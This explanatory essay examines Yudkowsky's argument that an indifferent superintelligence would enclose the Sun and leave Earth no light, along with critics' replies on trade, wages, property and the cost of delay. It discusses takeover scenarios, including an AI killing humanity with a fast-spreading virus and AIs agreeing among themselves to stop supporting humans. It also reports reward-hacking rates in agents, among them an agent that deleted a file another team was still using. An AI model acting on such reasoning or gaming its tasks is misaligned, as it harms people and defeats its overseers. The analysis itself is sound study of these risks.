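# Yudkowsky's "ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth" and its critics

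## What the post argues and how far the argument reaches

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* in September 2024, first as a Twitter thread. Another user then copied it, with his permission, to LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In the essay he argues a fairly narrow point, that the sheer size of the solar system gives people no reason to expect very powerful AI to leave them alone. The essay led to a long dispute, partly about whether he is right and partly about how much would follow if he were.

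The view Yudkowsky attacks is common among effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), a loose online movement that wants developers to build AI as fast as possible. They say space holds so much more matter and energy than Earth that an AI with access to space would have no use for Earth's resources. The tweet that prompted the thread also denied that anyone could make AIs care about humans, so the only reassurance it offered was the size of the solar system.

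An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far more capable than all of humanity at almost every task. An AI is indifferent to humans if its goals give no weight to whether they live or die. A Dyson swarm, which Yudkowsky calls a Dyson shell or sphere, is a shell of solar collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. The collectors give off waste heat, so a planet outside the shell would get infrared radiation instead of daylight.

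*On Eating the Sun*, an essay from January 2025, explains why an AI would want to use the Sun. The Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and by physical law, the energy a computer contains limits its speed and memory. An AI with a great deal of computing to do would find nothing comparable nearby.

### The price of a hole

Sparing Earth, on Yudkowsky's account, means leaving a hole in the swarm. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth is therefore

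π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky took his figure, 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, from OpenAI's o1 model and checked only the order of magnitude himself. A commenter on LessWrong later did the exact geometry and got 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77.18, which he says Arnault would refuse. Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, so this is the same fraction of his fortune as Earth receives of the Sun's light.

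One commenter objected that the figure is much too high, since a superintelligence would also have the rest of the reachable universe, which lowers the share by another factor of about 10²⁰. The correction is fair but changes little, because Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a superintelligence would have to give up some resources to leave Earth its sunlight.

### The argument in steps

The essay has since acquired a new title, and MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* reproduces the whole of it, with Yudkowsky's follow-up remarks. He nowhere sets the argument out as a list of premises, but the text supports this one:

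1. At least one superintelligence will have the power to enclose the Sun, and goals that it can always serve a little better with a little more energy.
2. Leaving a hole for Earth would cost it some energy.
3. It is indifferent to humans.
4. Humans can offer it nothing worth the price of the hole that it couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere.
5. A capable agent does not give up resources, even a tiny fraction of them, for an outcome to which its goals give no weight.

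Conclusion: it will not leave the hole.

Premise 2 is a matter of geometry. For premise 4, Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage does not protect those whose upkeep costs more than their work brings in. Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky assumes premise 3. He believes that nobody knows how to make an AI care about humans, but he calls that a different and longer argument. So the essay is about what an indifferent superintelligence would do, not whether a superintelligence would be indifferent. Much of the later quarrel comes from treating these two questions as one.

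He does add one calculation that shows how little the Sun's size matters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about humans could therefore keep them alive in a solar system with far fewer resources than this one.

To put the same point in algebra, suppose a superintelligence scores its results as *E* + *wh*, where *E* is the share of the Sun's output that it collects, *h* is 1 if Earth keeps its light and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the weight its goals give to Earth's survival. If sparing the planet has no other downsides, the superintelligence leaves Earth its light only if *w* is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A weight of one billionth would be enough, but an indifferent superintelligence, for which *w* is zero, would take the light however little energy it gained.

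### Would Arnault really say no?

The analogy drew more criticism than the argument did. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a commenter whom another calls Zack pointed out that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity, so someone who expected so rich a man to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter put Arnault's giving at around $100 million. That is about 0.06% of $170 billion, more than a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Zack's complaint was that the analogy fails as an illustration, not that superintelligences will be charitable too.

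Yudkowsky had dealt with this in an earlier version on Twitter. According to a commenter who remembered it, he used Bill Gates as the example and granted that Gates gives money away, but insisted that Gates does so for his own purposes and won't give it to you. Yudkowsky expected readers to fixate on Gates's philanthropy, so he replaced Gates with Arnault and dropped the paragraph. The commenter thought on reflection that he should have kept it, which seems right, since it contained the actual reply.

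Others argued that Earth differs from a stranger who writes to Arnault begging for money. Arnault can't give $77 to everyone alive, because that would come to more than $600 billion, but there is only one Earth. One commenter thought that Arnault probably would spend $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. The reply was a speech in which an imaginary GPT-100 asks why humans should have a better claim than its many other predecessors. If humans get an Earth, it says, GPT-99 will want one too. It also asks how much of Africa humans set aside for the other primates. The answers were that humans have a special place as the species that started AI, and that they do keep national parks. Both sides are guessing at what a superintelligence would care about, and premise 3 already stipulates that it doesn't care about humans.

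The more interesting objection is that humans already have the sunlight and are asking to keep it, not to receive it as a gift. One commenter on the essay under its first title proposed a different story. In it, you start a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault takes it over against your will and builds it into one that makes $170 billion a year. You ask him to keep paying you the $77 as a pension so that you don't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, but conceded that superintelligences might not.

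The pension story makes refusal look monstrous, but if it persuades Arnault, that is because he has some sense of fairness or because other people are watching. An indifferent AI by definition has no sense of fairness, so the mere fact that humans had the sunlight first gives it no motive to leave them any. Even a wholly selfish agent might have reason to care about being watched, but that depends on who is watching and what they can do.

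Yudkowsky's follow-up makes much the same argument. He says he meant only that a powerful mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, but whether he does depends almost entirely on his wanting it and very little on his $170 billion. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because if Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money before the three-billionth, and there are many more possible things than that.

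This defends premise 5 but weakens the analogy. If the outcome depends entirely on the wish, Arnault's behaviour is poor evidence about minds without it, because he is a human with many wishes that concern other people. Premise 5 doesn't need the Arnault example, since it nearly defines what it means for a goal to give something no weight.

### Why take all of it?

An AI could be completely indifferent to humans and still leave the Sun alone if it needed only a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky recognizes that his argument depends on ruling this out for at least one superintelligence, and he spends longer on it than on anything else.

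Yudkowsky begins with competition between AI companies. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call that a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would carry on. Companies advertise that their systems will cure cancer and ageing, and an unambitious AI won't do that. He concludes that a few unambitious superintelligences are no safeguard. They would all have to be unambitious, or the unambitious ones would have to restrain the rest.

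Yudkowsky then describes how developers reward a model for chains of reasoning that reach correct answers, which teaches it to notice errors, back up and try another route. He calls this "going hard". His example, then recent, is OpenAI's 2024 test of o1 on a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a way round the fault and got the answer anyway. He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which has nothing like human passion but still defends every pawn, because tenacity is part of any general search for winning positions. Someone could build a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain, but he thinks it would be no simpler to build.

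Yudkowsky considers the objection that some clever people don't want to run the world. He replies that nobody has ever offered it to them, so their lack of interest is weaker evidence than it seems.

He also makes two more technical arguments, reluctantly, because he expects people to misread them. One concerns satisficers, agents that stop looking once a result is good enough, as opposed to maximizers, which always prefer more. A satisficer can get a good-enough result by building a maximizer. Just as a very lazy person might find it easiest to have a tireless servant, a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, or rewrite itself. But plenty of other plans also reach a good-enough result, including plans that leave the Sun alone, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer the maximizer to those. The argument shows that modest goals don't guarantee modest behaviour, but not that they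 lead to a Dyson swarm.

The other argument seems stronger because it requires only one of an AI's goals to be unlimited, though it rests on a guess about what training tends to produce. Training will probably give an AI a jumble of goals, perhaps a hundred. A goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. If even one goal has no such limits, the AI can always do slightly better on it with slightly more energy, and that is enough to make it want all of the Sun's energy.

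### Programs that ease off

Commenters offered counterexamples, mostly from board games. HexHex, a program that plays Hex, was trained with a reward based only on its estimated probability of winning. One commenter said that unless developers train such programs not to, they sometimes ease off once a win is safe, which Yudkowsky had said a simple player wouldn't do.

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, even lost games this way. Researchers built an opponent that took a small patch of the board and left KataGo with a large one. KataGo estimated that it would win whether or not it made another move, so it passed. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game, and the opponent won because of a quirk in the scoring rules.

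DeepMind's AlphaGo has a milder version of the habit. In a video series on AlphaGo's games against itself, the professional player Michael Redmond noticed that the winning side often needlessly gives up points near the end. A lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves left shrinks to half a point, the smallest possible margin, but never to a loss. The commenter who described this had heard that Go programs built to maximize the point margin play much more aggressively.

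Commenters disputed even the Stockfish example. One posted two games in which Stockfish lost five and six pawns. A second pointed out that the six-pawn game ended with three pawns for the human and two for Stockfish, which hardly showed generosity. A third said that a player who goes hunting for pawns merely loses faster. Still, it is easier to get something from an opponent with a different goal. A defender of Yudkowsky even described an unbeatable Stockfish that would give pawns away after checking that it was far ahead and would stay far ahead without them. The defender agreed that this would work, but said it requires an additional rule.

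AlphaGo needed no additional rule to be easygoing. Its objective had a ceiling, since a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty, and once it reached that ceiling it had no reason to try harder. Yudkowsky's claim that the easygoing player is no simpler to build therefore fails for objectives of this type. Premise 1 requires that some superintelligence have at least one goal with no ceiling, or with a ceiling too high to reach even with all of the Sun's energy.

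This offers Earth little comfort, though. AlphaGo drops points through carelessness, not regard for its opponent, and an AI with more energy than it needed might or might not leave Earth's share. KataGo also lost games because of its habit as soon as it met an opponent that exploited it. A Go program near the end of a game can be practically certain of the result, but an AI with a limited aim in the real world would seldom be that certain, and more resources would usually increase its certainty a little.

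### How far today's models go

The commenter who brought up HexHex also made a broader claim, that an agent's persistence and its ability have different sources. Giving up is one of the actions an agent can choose at each step, and developers could reward it in the cases where people would have wanted it, with little harm to performance elsewhere. They would have a commercial reason to do so, because businesses want a model that explains why a task isn't feasible rather than one that forces its way through.

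The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides some evidence on this. It records how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

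Models differ widely in how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also differ between models from the same company. Gray Swan gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Evidently, models trained on hard problems can still differ a lot in how far they will go to finish a task.

An agent's circumstances also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model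 evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

These numbers are evidence against a simple reading of the o1 story, in which every improvement in problem-solving makes a model more ruthless. They are less informative about premise 1, because cheating is only a rough measure of persistence. An agent can work hard at a problem without breaking a rule, and we can't tell from a low rate of cheating whether a model's goals have a ceiling. Yudkowsky had also allowed that training might stop a model from doing strange things on familiar kinds of problem, at least until the model was smart enough to reflect on its own training. And his point about competition concerns the most driven AI that anyone builds, so a low average rate of cheating doesn't answer it if one developer releases a model that cheats in most of its runs.

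### The title and the text

The essay concludes that if superintelligences exist and don't care about you, they won't spare you a little sunlight. The original title omitted this condition. One commenter divided Yudkowsky's wider case into three claims: people will build a superintelligence, it won't value humans for their own sake, and it will kill them. On this reading, the essay defends only the step from the second claim to the third.

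Another commenter wished the title had made this clear. The commenter wrote that the essay argues that superintelligences won't spare humanity for the sake of trade, but doesn't address whether they might do so for some other reason, as many people on LessWrong expect. The person who made the cross-post had first suggested calling it "Bernard Arnault won't give you $77", and Yudkowsky had asked for something that got to the point. After the complaint, the title became *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which at least names the argument Yudkowsky disputes. Another suggestion, to put "unaligned" before "superintelligences", wasn't adopted, so the title alone still reads as an unconditional prediction.

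A more serious complaint was that Yudkowsky had picked an easy target. One commenter called his conditional claim obvious and asked him to answer Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had argued, in comments under posts by MIRI's Nate Soares, that a superintelligence might care slightly about what happens to humans. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, had endorsed those arguments almost entirely. The commenter said that three thousand words against people who misapply comparative advantage don't justify concluding that superintelligence will kill everyone, if there are other reasons why it might not.

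Some readers replied that there is a time for basic arguments. Yudkowsky gives his own defence in an addendum, where he says that his opponents keep changing the subject. When he explains that an AI won't give up sunlight for no reason, they say that AIs will love us like parents, and when he explains why they won't, they say that the solar system is large. He wants readers to settle whether one step is valid before moving to another.

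That advice is good for anyone who switches between the two claims, but Christiano holds a version of both at once. Yudkowsky is right that if a superintelligence gives humans no weight at all, it doesn't matter that Earth receives only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. But if it gives them even a very small weight, the smallness of that fraction could decide whether they live. Separately refuting the argument from size without care and the argument from parental love does not refute this combination.

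## Whether humans could pay for their sunlight by trade

A superintelligence that didn't care about humans might still let Earth have sunlight in exchange for something humans could offer. People often trade with strangers they don't care about, and comparative advantage seems to ensure that even the least productive person has something to sell. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which both make hotdogs and buns.

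### Hotdogs and buns

Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours, and Sylvania works 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50.

Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, and both have what they wanted. Freedonia has worked 4 × 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 25 hours, one fewer than without trade, and Sylvania has worked 4.5 × 10 = 45 hours, five fewer.

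This works because making a hotdog means giving up a different number of buns in each country. In the time each takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Both gain by trading at any rate between those two, such as the 2 buns per hotdog used here, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. In the example, Sylvanians need no food, and Freedonians never consider moving into Sylvania and putting their own bakers there.

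In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), the LessWrong user Sherrinford bases the argument on ownership instead. Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency, so his result applies only to parties who can choose to be left alone. If the ruler of England conquered Portugal, he would still want the Portuguese to make whatever they made at the least relative cost, but they might get nothing in return. Sherrinford concludes that the theory doesn't apply to a superintelligence that can take what it wants.

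These worries are separate, because a conqueror can rob people whose work is valuable, and people who own no land can starve even if nobody breaks the law.

### Rent on a plot of sunlight

An example shows how someone could starve in a free market. Suppose a plot of land gets just enough sunlight to feed one person. Each day, an AI that covered the plot with solar panels could use the power to make 1,000 machine parts or run 100 tests, while a person living there could make 10 parts or run 5 tests.

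The AI gives up making 10 parts for each test it runs, while the human gives up only 2. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in testing, and the AI would trade up to 10 parts for each test. As long as the human keeps the plot, both can gain from the deal, and the human can earn up to 50 parts a day instead of 10. But the plot is worth 1,000 parts a day to the AI, and a human who had to rent it could offer at most 50.

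In general, a human who has to buy energy can live on wages only if

*V* ≥ *pe*,

where *V* is the most that anyone would pay for a day of the human's work, *e* is the energy the human needs each day, and *p* is what a unit of energy is worth in its best other use. Comparative advantage makes *V* greater than zero but says nothing about *pe*. Even the first part can fail if employing humans has costs of its own. A commenter on Sherrinford's post compared it to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

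Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a general version of this result: in an economy where computers can do all valuable work, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work. In the example, the AI could run the human's five tests with 5% of the plot's power, so the human's work would be worth 5% of the 1,000 parts, or 50. The human could pay for the whole plot only if the AI needed all of the plot's power to do the human's work.

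So an AI that gets even slightly more than humans do out of a unit of energy, in every kind of work, can outbid them for it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans were the best use of sunlight by a superintelligence's standards. This assumption seems reasonable for an AI that can redesign its own hardware, though he doesn't argue for it at length.

### The horses

Yudkowsky uses horses as his example of labour that became worth less than its upkeep. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked in a 2012 Marginal Revolution post, *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* Engines, above all in tractors, replaced draft horses, and owners sold many of the horses for meat. According to a commenter on Sherrinford's post, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. It has since risen to about 6.65 million, which the commenter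 attributed to people's enjoyment of riding.

Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that they didn't run short of food either, since calories became cheaper. But their work no longer justified the stable space in towns and the human time they needed, because both had become more valuable for other things.

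Maxwell Tabarrok, who expects human work to keep its value, took up the comparison with horses in *What About The Horses?* (2025). The discussion of his earlier *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* includes three differences he relies on: humans and AIs are not perfect substitutes, as horses and engines were; humans can use new technology and capital; and humans own the AIs and will spend part of the proceeds on each other's services. These are good reasons to doubt that office software will replace clerks as tractors replaced horses. They are weaker when applied to a superintelligence, which could use the same technology better and which, in Yudkowsky's scenario, nobody owns.

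### Wages when AI bids for energy

Smith makes the most careful case that wages could stay high. He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but argues that people will still have well-paid work if something limits AI that doesn't limit humans. He suggests computing power as that limit. Suppose a unit of it can earn $1,000 doing an hour of a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces only $200. It then makes sense to use the computing power for engineering and leave the medical work to the human doctor.

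Energy is a different matter because humans need it too. Smith says that if making more computing power takes only more energy, it could make economic sense to starve humans to run more AI. He doubts this will happen, because chip factories are a costly bottleneck and governments would probably step in. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he complained that readers had missed this condition about energy, and he called for laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy. But an AI that can build a Dyson swarm can presumably make the chips it needs, and laws may not constrain it.

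Matthew Barnett, who criticized Yudkowsky's essay at length on LessWrong, is more pessimistic than Smith about wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, extended to include land:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *aA* *L*ᵃ⁻¹ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can replace people in every job, adds to *L*. If labour and capital both grow by a factor *s* while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of *s*⁻ᶜ. For instance, if *c* is 0.1, a millionfold increase in labour and capital cuts the wage to about a quarter of its original level.

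Better technology raises *A* and could outweigh this for many years. But Barnett argues that technology has physical limits, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. Once it reaches those limits, scarce land and energy pull wages down. In an economy of humans, wages stop falling at subsistence, because workers starve and labour becomes scarce again. If AGIs can do the same work on less energy, wages can fall below what humans need to live. Barnett guesses that this has a one in three chance of happening within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

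Steven Byrnes's *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) explains why economists disagree so sharply about this. Extra workers have always found new things to do, which suggests that AI labour will stay expensive, but manufacturers have also always managed to make popular goods more cheaply, which suggests that it will become cheap. Byrnes thinks that anyone who takes both principles seriously has to expect the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year, which most economists find absurd. He guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. Humans competing at that price couldn't earn enough to buy food.

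*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which farmland in one region after another becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops. Machines put down the few violent protests, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the end of farming.

People can have income other than wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to live very well on investments and government payments while wages collapse. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce but only citizens qualify for most welfare benefits. The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in an optimistic forecast. But they are right to distinguish wages from income. A rent of nearly 1,000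 parts a day would starve a tenant, but someone who owned the plot of sunlight could charge the AI that much and never work again, provided the AI paid.

### Why a selfish AI might pay

Barnett argued in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay that humans might be able to pay for their sunlight by trade. He said Yudkowsky shows that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee humans a good price, but not that they will have nothing worth buying. Workers routinely sell billionaires labour worth far more than $77. Customers don't have to care about the Amish to buy their crafts, and in an enormous economy a tiny share of demand for human-made things could support everyone.

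He is right that the essay leaves this open. The Amish example is less convincing, because the Amish sell to humans, who have human tastes. One commenter worried that an AI with a taste for human products might have other, nastier uses for humans. The commenter also said that if even one person were free to make unlimited copies of himself, competition from the copies would drive wages back down to subsistence.

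Barnett mainly argues that an AI would lose more than it gained by attacking humans, whatever they can produce. Humans would fight back, the AI would have to overcome whatever laws and norms protect them, and it would get a reputation for violence among the other AIs it deals with. It would gain only some atoms that it could easily find elsewhere. Barnett stresses that the losses don't have to be large. The United States could conquer Costa Rica without much trouble, but it doesn't, because it would gain even less than it would lose.

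This exposes a gap in the essay. An AI would lose energy by leaving a hole in the swarm, but taking the light from people who want to keep it would involve losses too. Yudkowsky needs the further premise that the AI would lose less by using force than it would gain from the light. Barnett's comparison also has a gap. He weighs the losses from using force against the value of the atoms in human bodies, which have almost perfect substitutes, but an AI that already uses all the other sunlight has no spare supply to substitute for Earth's.

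Barnett also argues that an AI wouldn't need good values to obey the law. He imagines a man who cares about no one else but behaves much like any other citizen, because cheats lose trading partners and go to prison. He thinks other AIs, rather than human police, will enforce the law on superintelligences, under a legal system that descends from today's and keeps many of its property protections.

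### Whether AIs could agree to stop paying

The best reply accepts all of this for the sake of argument. If AIs get rich within the law, they will eventually produce everything, while humans produce nothing and live on rents or taxes. Every AI could then have more if they all stopped supporting humans. Barnett's position depends on the AIs never agreeing to do this, but the commenter who raised the point thought such an agreement shouldn't be very hard for superintelligences to reach.

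Barnett answered that a split may not naturally fall between AIs and humans. Intelligence takes computing power, so companies will run many AIs that are no more intelligent than their jobs require, and some may be no more intelligent than people. The split might just as well be between workers and property owners. Quadrillions of AIs would also find it difficult to agree, and humans may find ways to make themselves more intelligent in the meantime.

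He also thinks AIs would fear the precedent. Most people leave Jeff Bezos his billions because they worry that a rule for taking his money could one day be used to take theirs, not out of kindness. An AI that helped rob humans would have the same reason to worry that it could be robbed next.

The commenter replied that superintelligences would probably have learned to align or control the lesser AIs, so large blocs of them would act as one. Once technology had stopped advancing, they could also foresee whether robbing humans would cause them trouble later.

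History supports the commenter's view of precedent. Europeans and their descendants took most of North America from its inhabitants and went on enforcing property rights among themselves. They could do this because they drew a clear line between people whose titles counted and everyone else, and hardly any settler had reason to fear ending up on the wrong side of it. Fear of setting a precedent would protect humans only if AIs saw no equally clear line between themselves and humans. That is possible if some AIs are uploaded people or have human-level abilities, but it is not something to rely on.

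Another commenter observed that only 8% of the past 3,500 years had been free of war. Barnett replied that even in wartime most people get most of what they want by trade. That is true, but it doesn't help the people who lose the wars. One reader asked how anyone could protect dogs' property, since people could cheat them out of it in every transaction. ASIs could cheat humans out of their property in the same way, without violence.

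### The price of force

Several readers thought that advanced technology would let an AI avoid the losses Barnett expected it to suffer in a war with humans. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could design tiny machines or a virus that spreads around the world before anyone notices symptoms and then kills everyone at once, so there would be no war. Barnett conceded that if killing humans had no downside at all, even a small gain would justify it. But he expects such technology to develop gradually and be widely shared, giving people time to build defences, perhaps including moving their minds out of biological bodies. His critics answered that nobody has a theory of how quickly AI abilities grow with investment, so a sudden leap by one system remains possible.

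Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, tries to show that humans could survive even without the means to fight back. His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants the zinc that humans own and produce. It can steal everything at once and get *S*, after which discouraged humans produce less and it gets only *s* in each later period. Or it can tax them and get *T* every period, where *S* > *T* > *s*. If δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, it prefers taxation when

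δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, δ must be at least 0.78. Thompson expects an AI that can live indefinitely to be that patient. He concludes that full predation is possible only if the AI has a short horizon and humans can neither punish it nor flee to a rival.

But his AI has no option to remove the humans and use their land and energy itself. Suppose that doing so brings it *R* every period after a one-off cost *C*. This beats taxation when

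(*R* − *T*) / (1 − δ) > *C*.

If *R* is 50 and δ is 0.99, the AI would give up as much as 2,000 to be rid of the humans, which equals 67 periods' worth of tax. Once humans yield less than their resources would without them, a more patient AI has more reason to use force, because force uses resources once and the extra energy comes in every later period. Thompson assumes in effect that *R* is lower than *T*, because he thinks humans have a comparative advantage in simple work. But humans could have that advantage and still yield less than their resources would without them, like the tenant who can offer 50 parts for a plot worth 1,000.

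Thompson also suggests that humans could refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI pays in advance. That might work for zinc that nobody has mined yet, but humans don't produce sunlight and can't threaten to withhold it.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a future in which AIs respect human property, at least for a while. Humans and AIs both accumulate capital, and the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Even a tiny share could be plenty to live on if the economy is huge. But the human and AI economies may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI might then stop respecting human ownership. Growiec and his colleagues make an exception for an AI economy that operates entirely in space.

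A Dyson swarm would darken Earth from space, and could do so without touching anything humans own, since owning land doesn't obviously include owning the sunlight that would reach it. The discussion of Byrnes's essay lists this among the harms that humans would need laws to prevent, along with pollution that kills people without breaking existing rules. Respect for property would protect the sunlight only if it covered light that nobody has claimed yet.

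## What sparing Earth would cost, and whether aliens or simulators would pay

If humans can't buy their sunlight and the AI doesn't respect their claim to it, their survival depends on what the AI would gain by killing them. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to life on Earth would have several reasons to destroy it.

Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight does in a day. An AI could use the Sun and also burn the biosphere, as long as it got more energy out than it put in, so the common reply that the Sun offers far more energy doesn't show that the biosphere would be spared. Even if the AI left the biosphere unburned, Earth would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun or taken it apart.

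Soares also thinks an AI would kill people for its own safety. Humans who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. Taking humans apart seems easier to him than monitoring them closely enough to stop them, since they would try hard to evade it.

The biosphere is worth very little as fuel. If Soares's figure is right, it holds about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, which the Sun emits in less than a thousandth of a second. That energy could matter only at the start, before the AI had many solar collectors. Soares suggests that an early boost might let its probes reach some extra galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range.

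### A billionth, a trillionth and a month

Christiano complained in the comments on Soares's post that it should have addressed the question quantitatively. He guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth by killing humans, and he called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. He thought sparing people would set an AI back more through delay, because industrializing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill many people. He found this scenario more plausible and more important than death by Dyson swarm. He thought keeping Earth habitable might slow an AI down by about a month, or by only hours or days if technology advanced as fast as MIRI tends to expect.

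Christiano also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on safety and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Carl Shulman added that several superintelligent guards for every human wouldn't use much energy compared with the humans themselves, and would just be more copies of the AIs and robots that protected everything else. Even if the guards used ten times as much energy as the people they guarded, the total would be 8,000 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. These estimates seem right for an AI civilization that has already won, but they are less convincing for the first weeks after a takeover, when an AI may have few machines to spare and a rival would be most dangerous.

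Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. A month's delay would therefore lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of it, which falls within Christiano's range. If alien civilizations are expanding towards Earth and would take whatever the AI reached too late, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million.

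An AI confined to the solar system would lose about the same share by waiting, because the Sun happens to have about five billion years left. The other losses depend heavily on how far the AI can travel. The table uses a rough estimate that the reachable universe contains 10²⁰ times as much as the solar system.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's remaining energy | Share of the reachable universe |
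|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The 800 gigawatts that human bodies use | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| One month of delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

An AI that can't leave the solar system would lose as much by leaving Earth its sunlight as by being delayed 27 months. If the AI can reach other galaxies, it would lose over a trillion times as much from a single second of delay as from sparing the sunlight. So Christiano is right that the argument should focus on delay, at least if the AI aims to expand beyond the solar system.

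The 800 gigawatts are a bare minimum for keeping human bodies running. They leave out the energy lost in farming and the machinery people would need for air and warmth. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that once AIs start taking Earth apart, oxygen, food and shelter become expensive manufactured goods. An AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival might not pay for a space habitat.

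### A gap in a moving swarm

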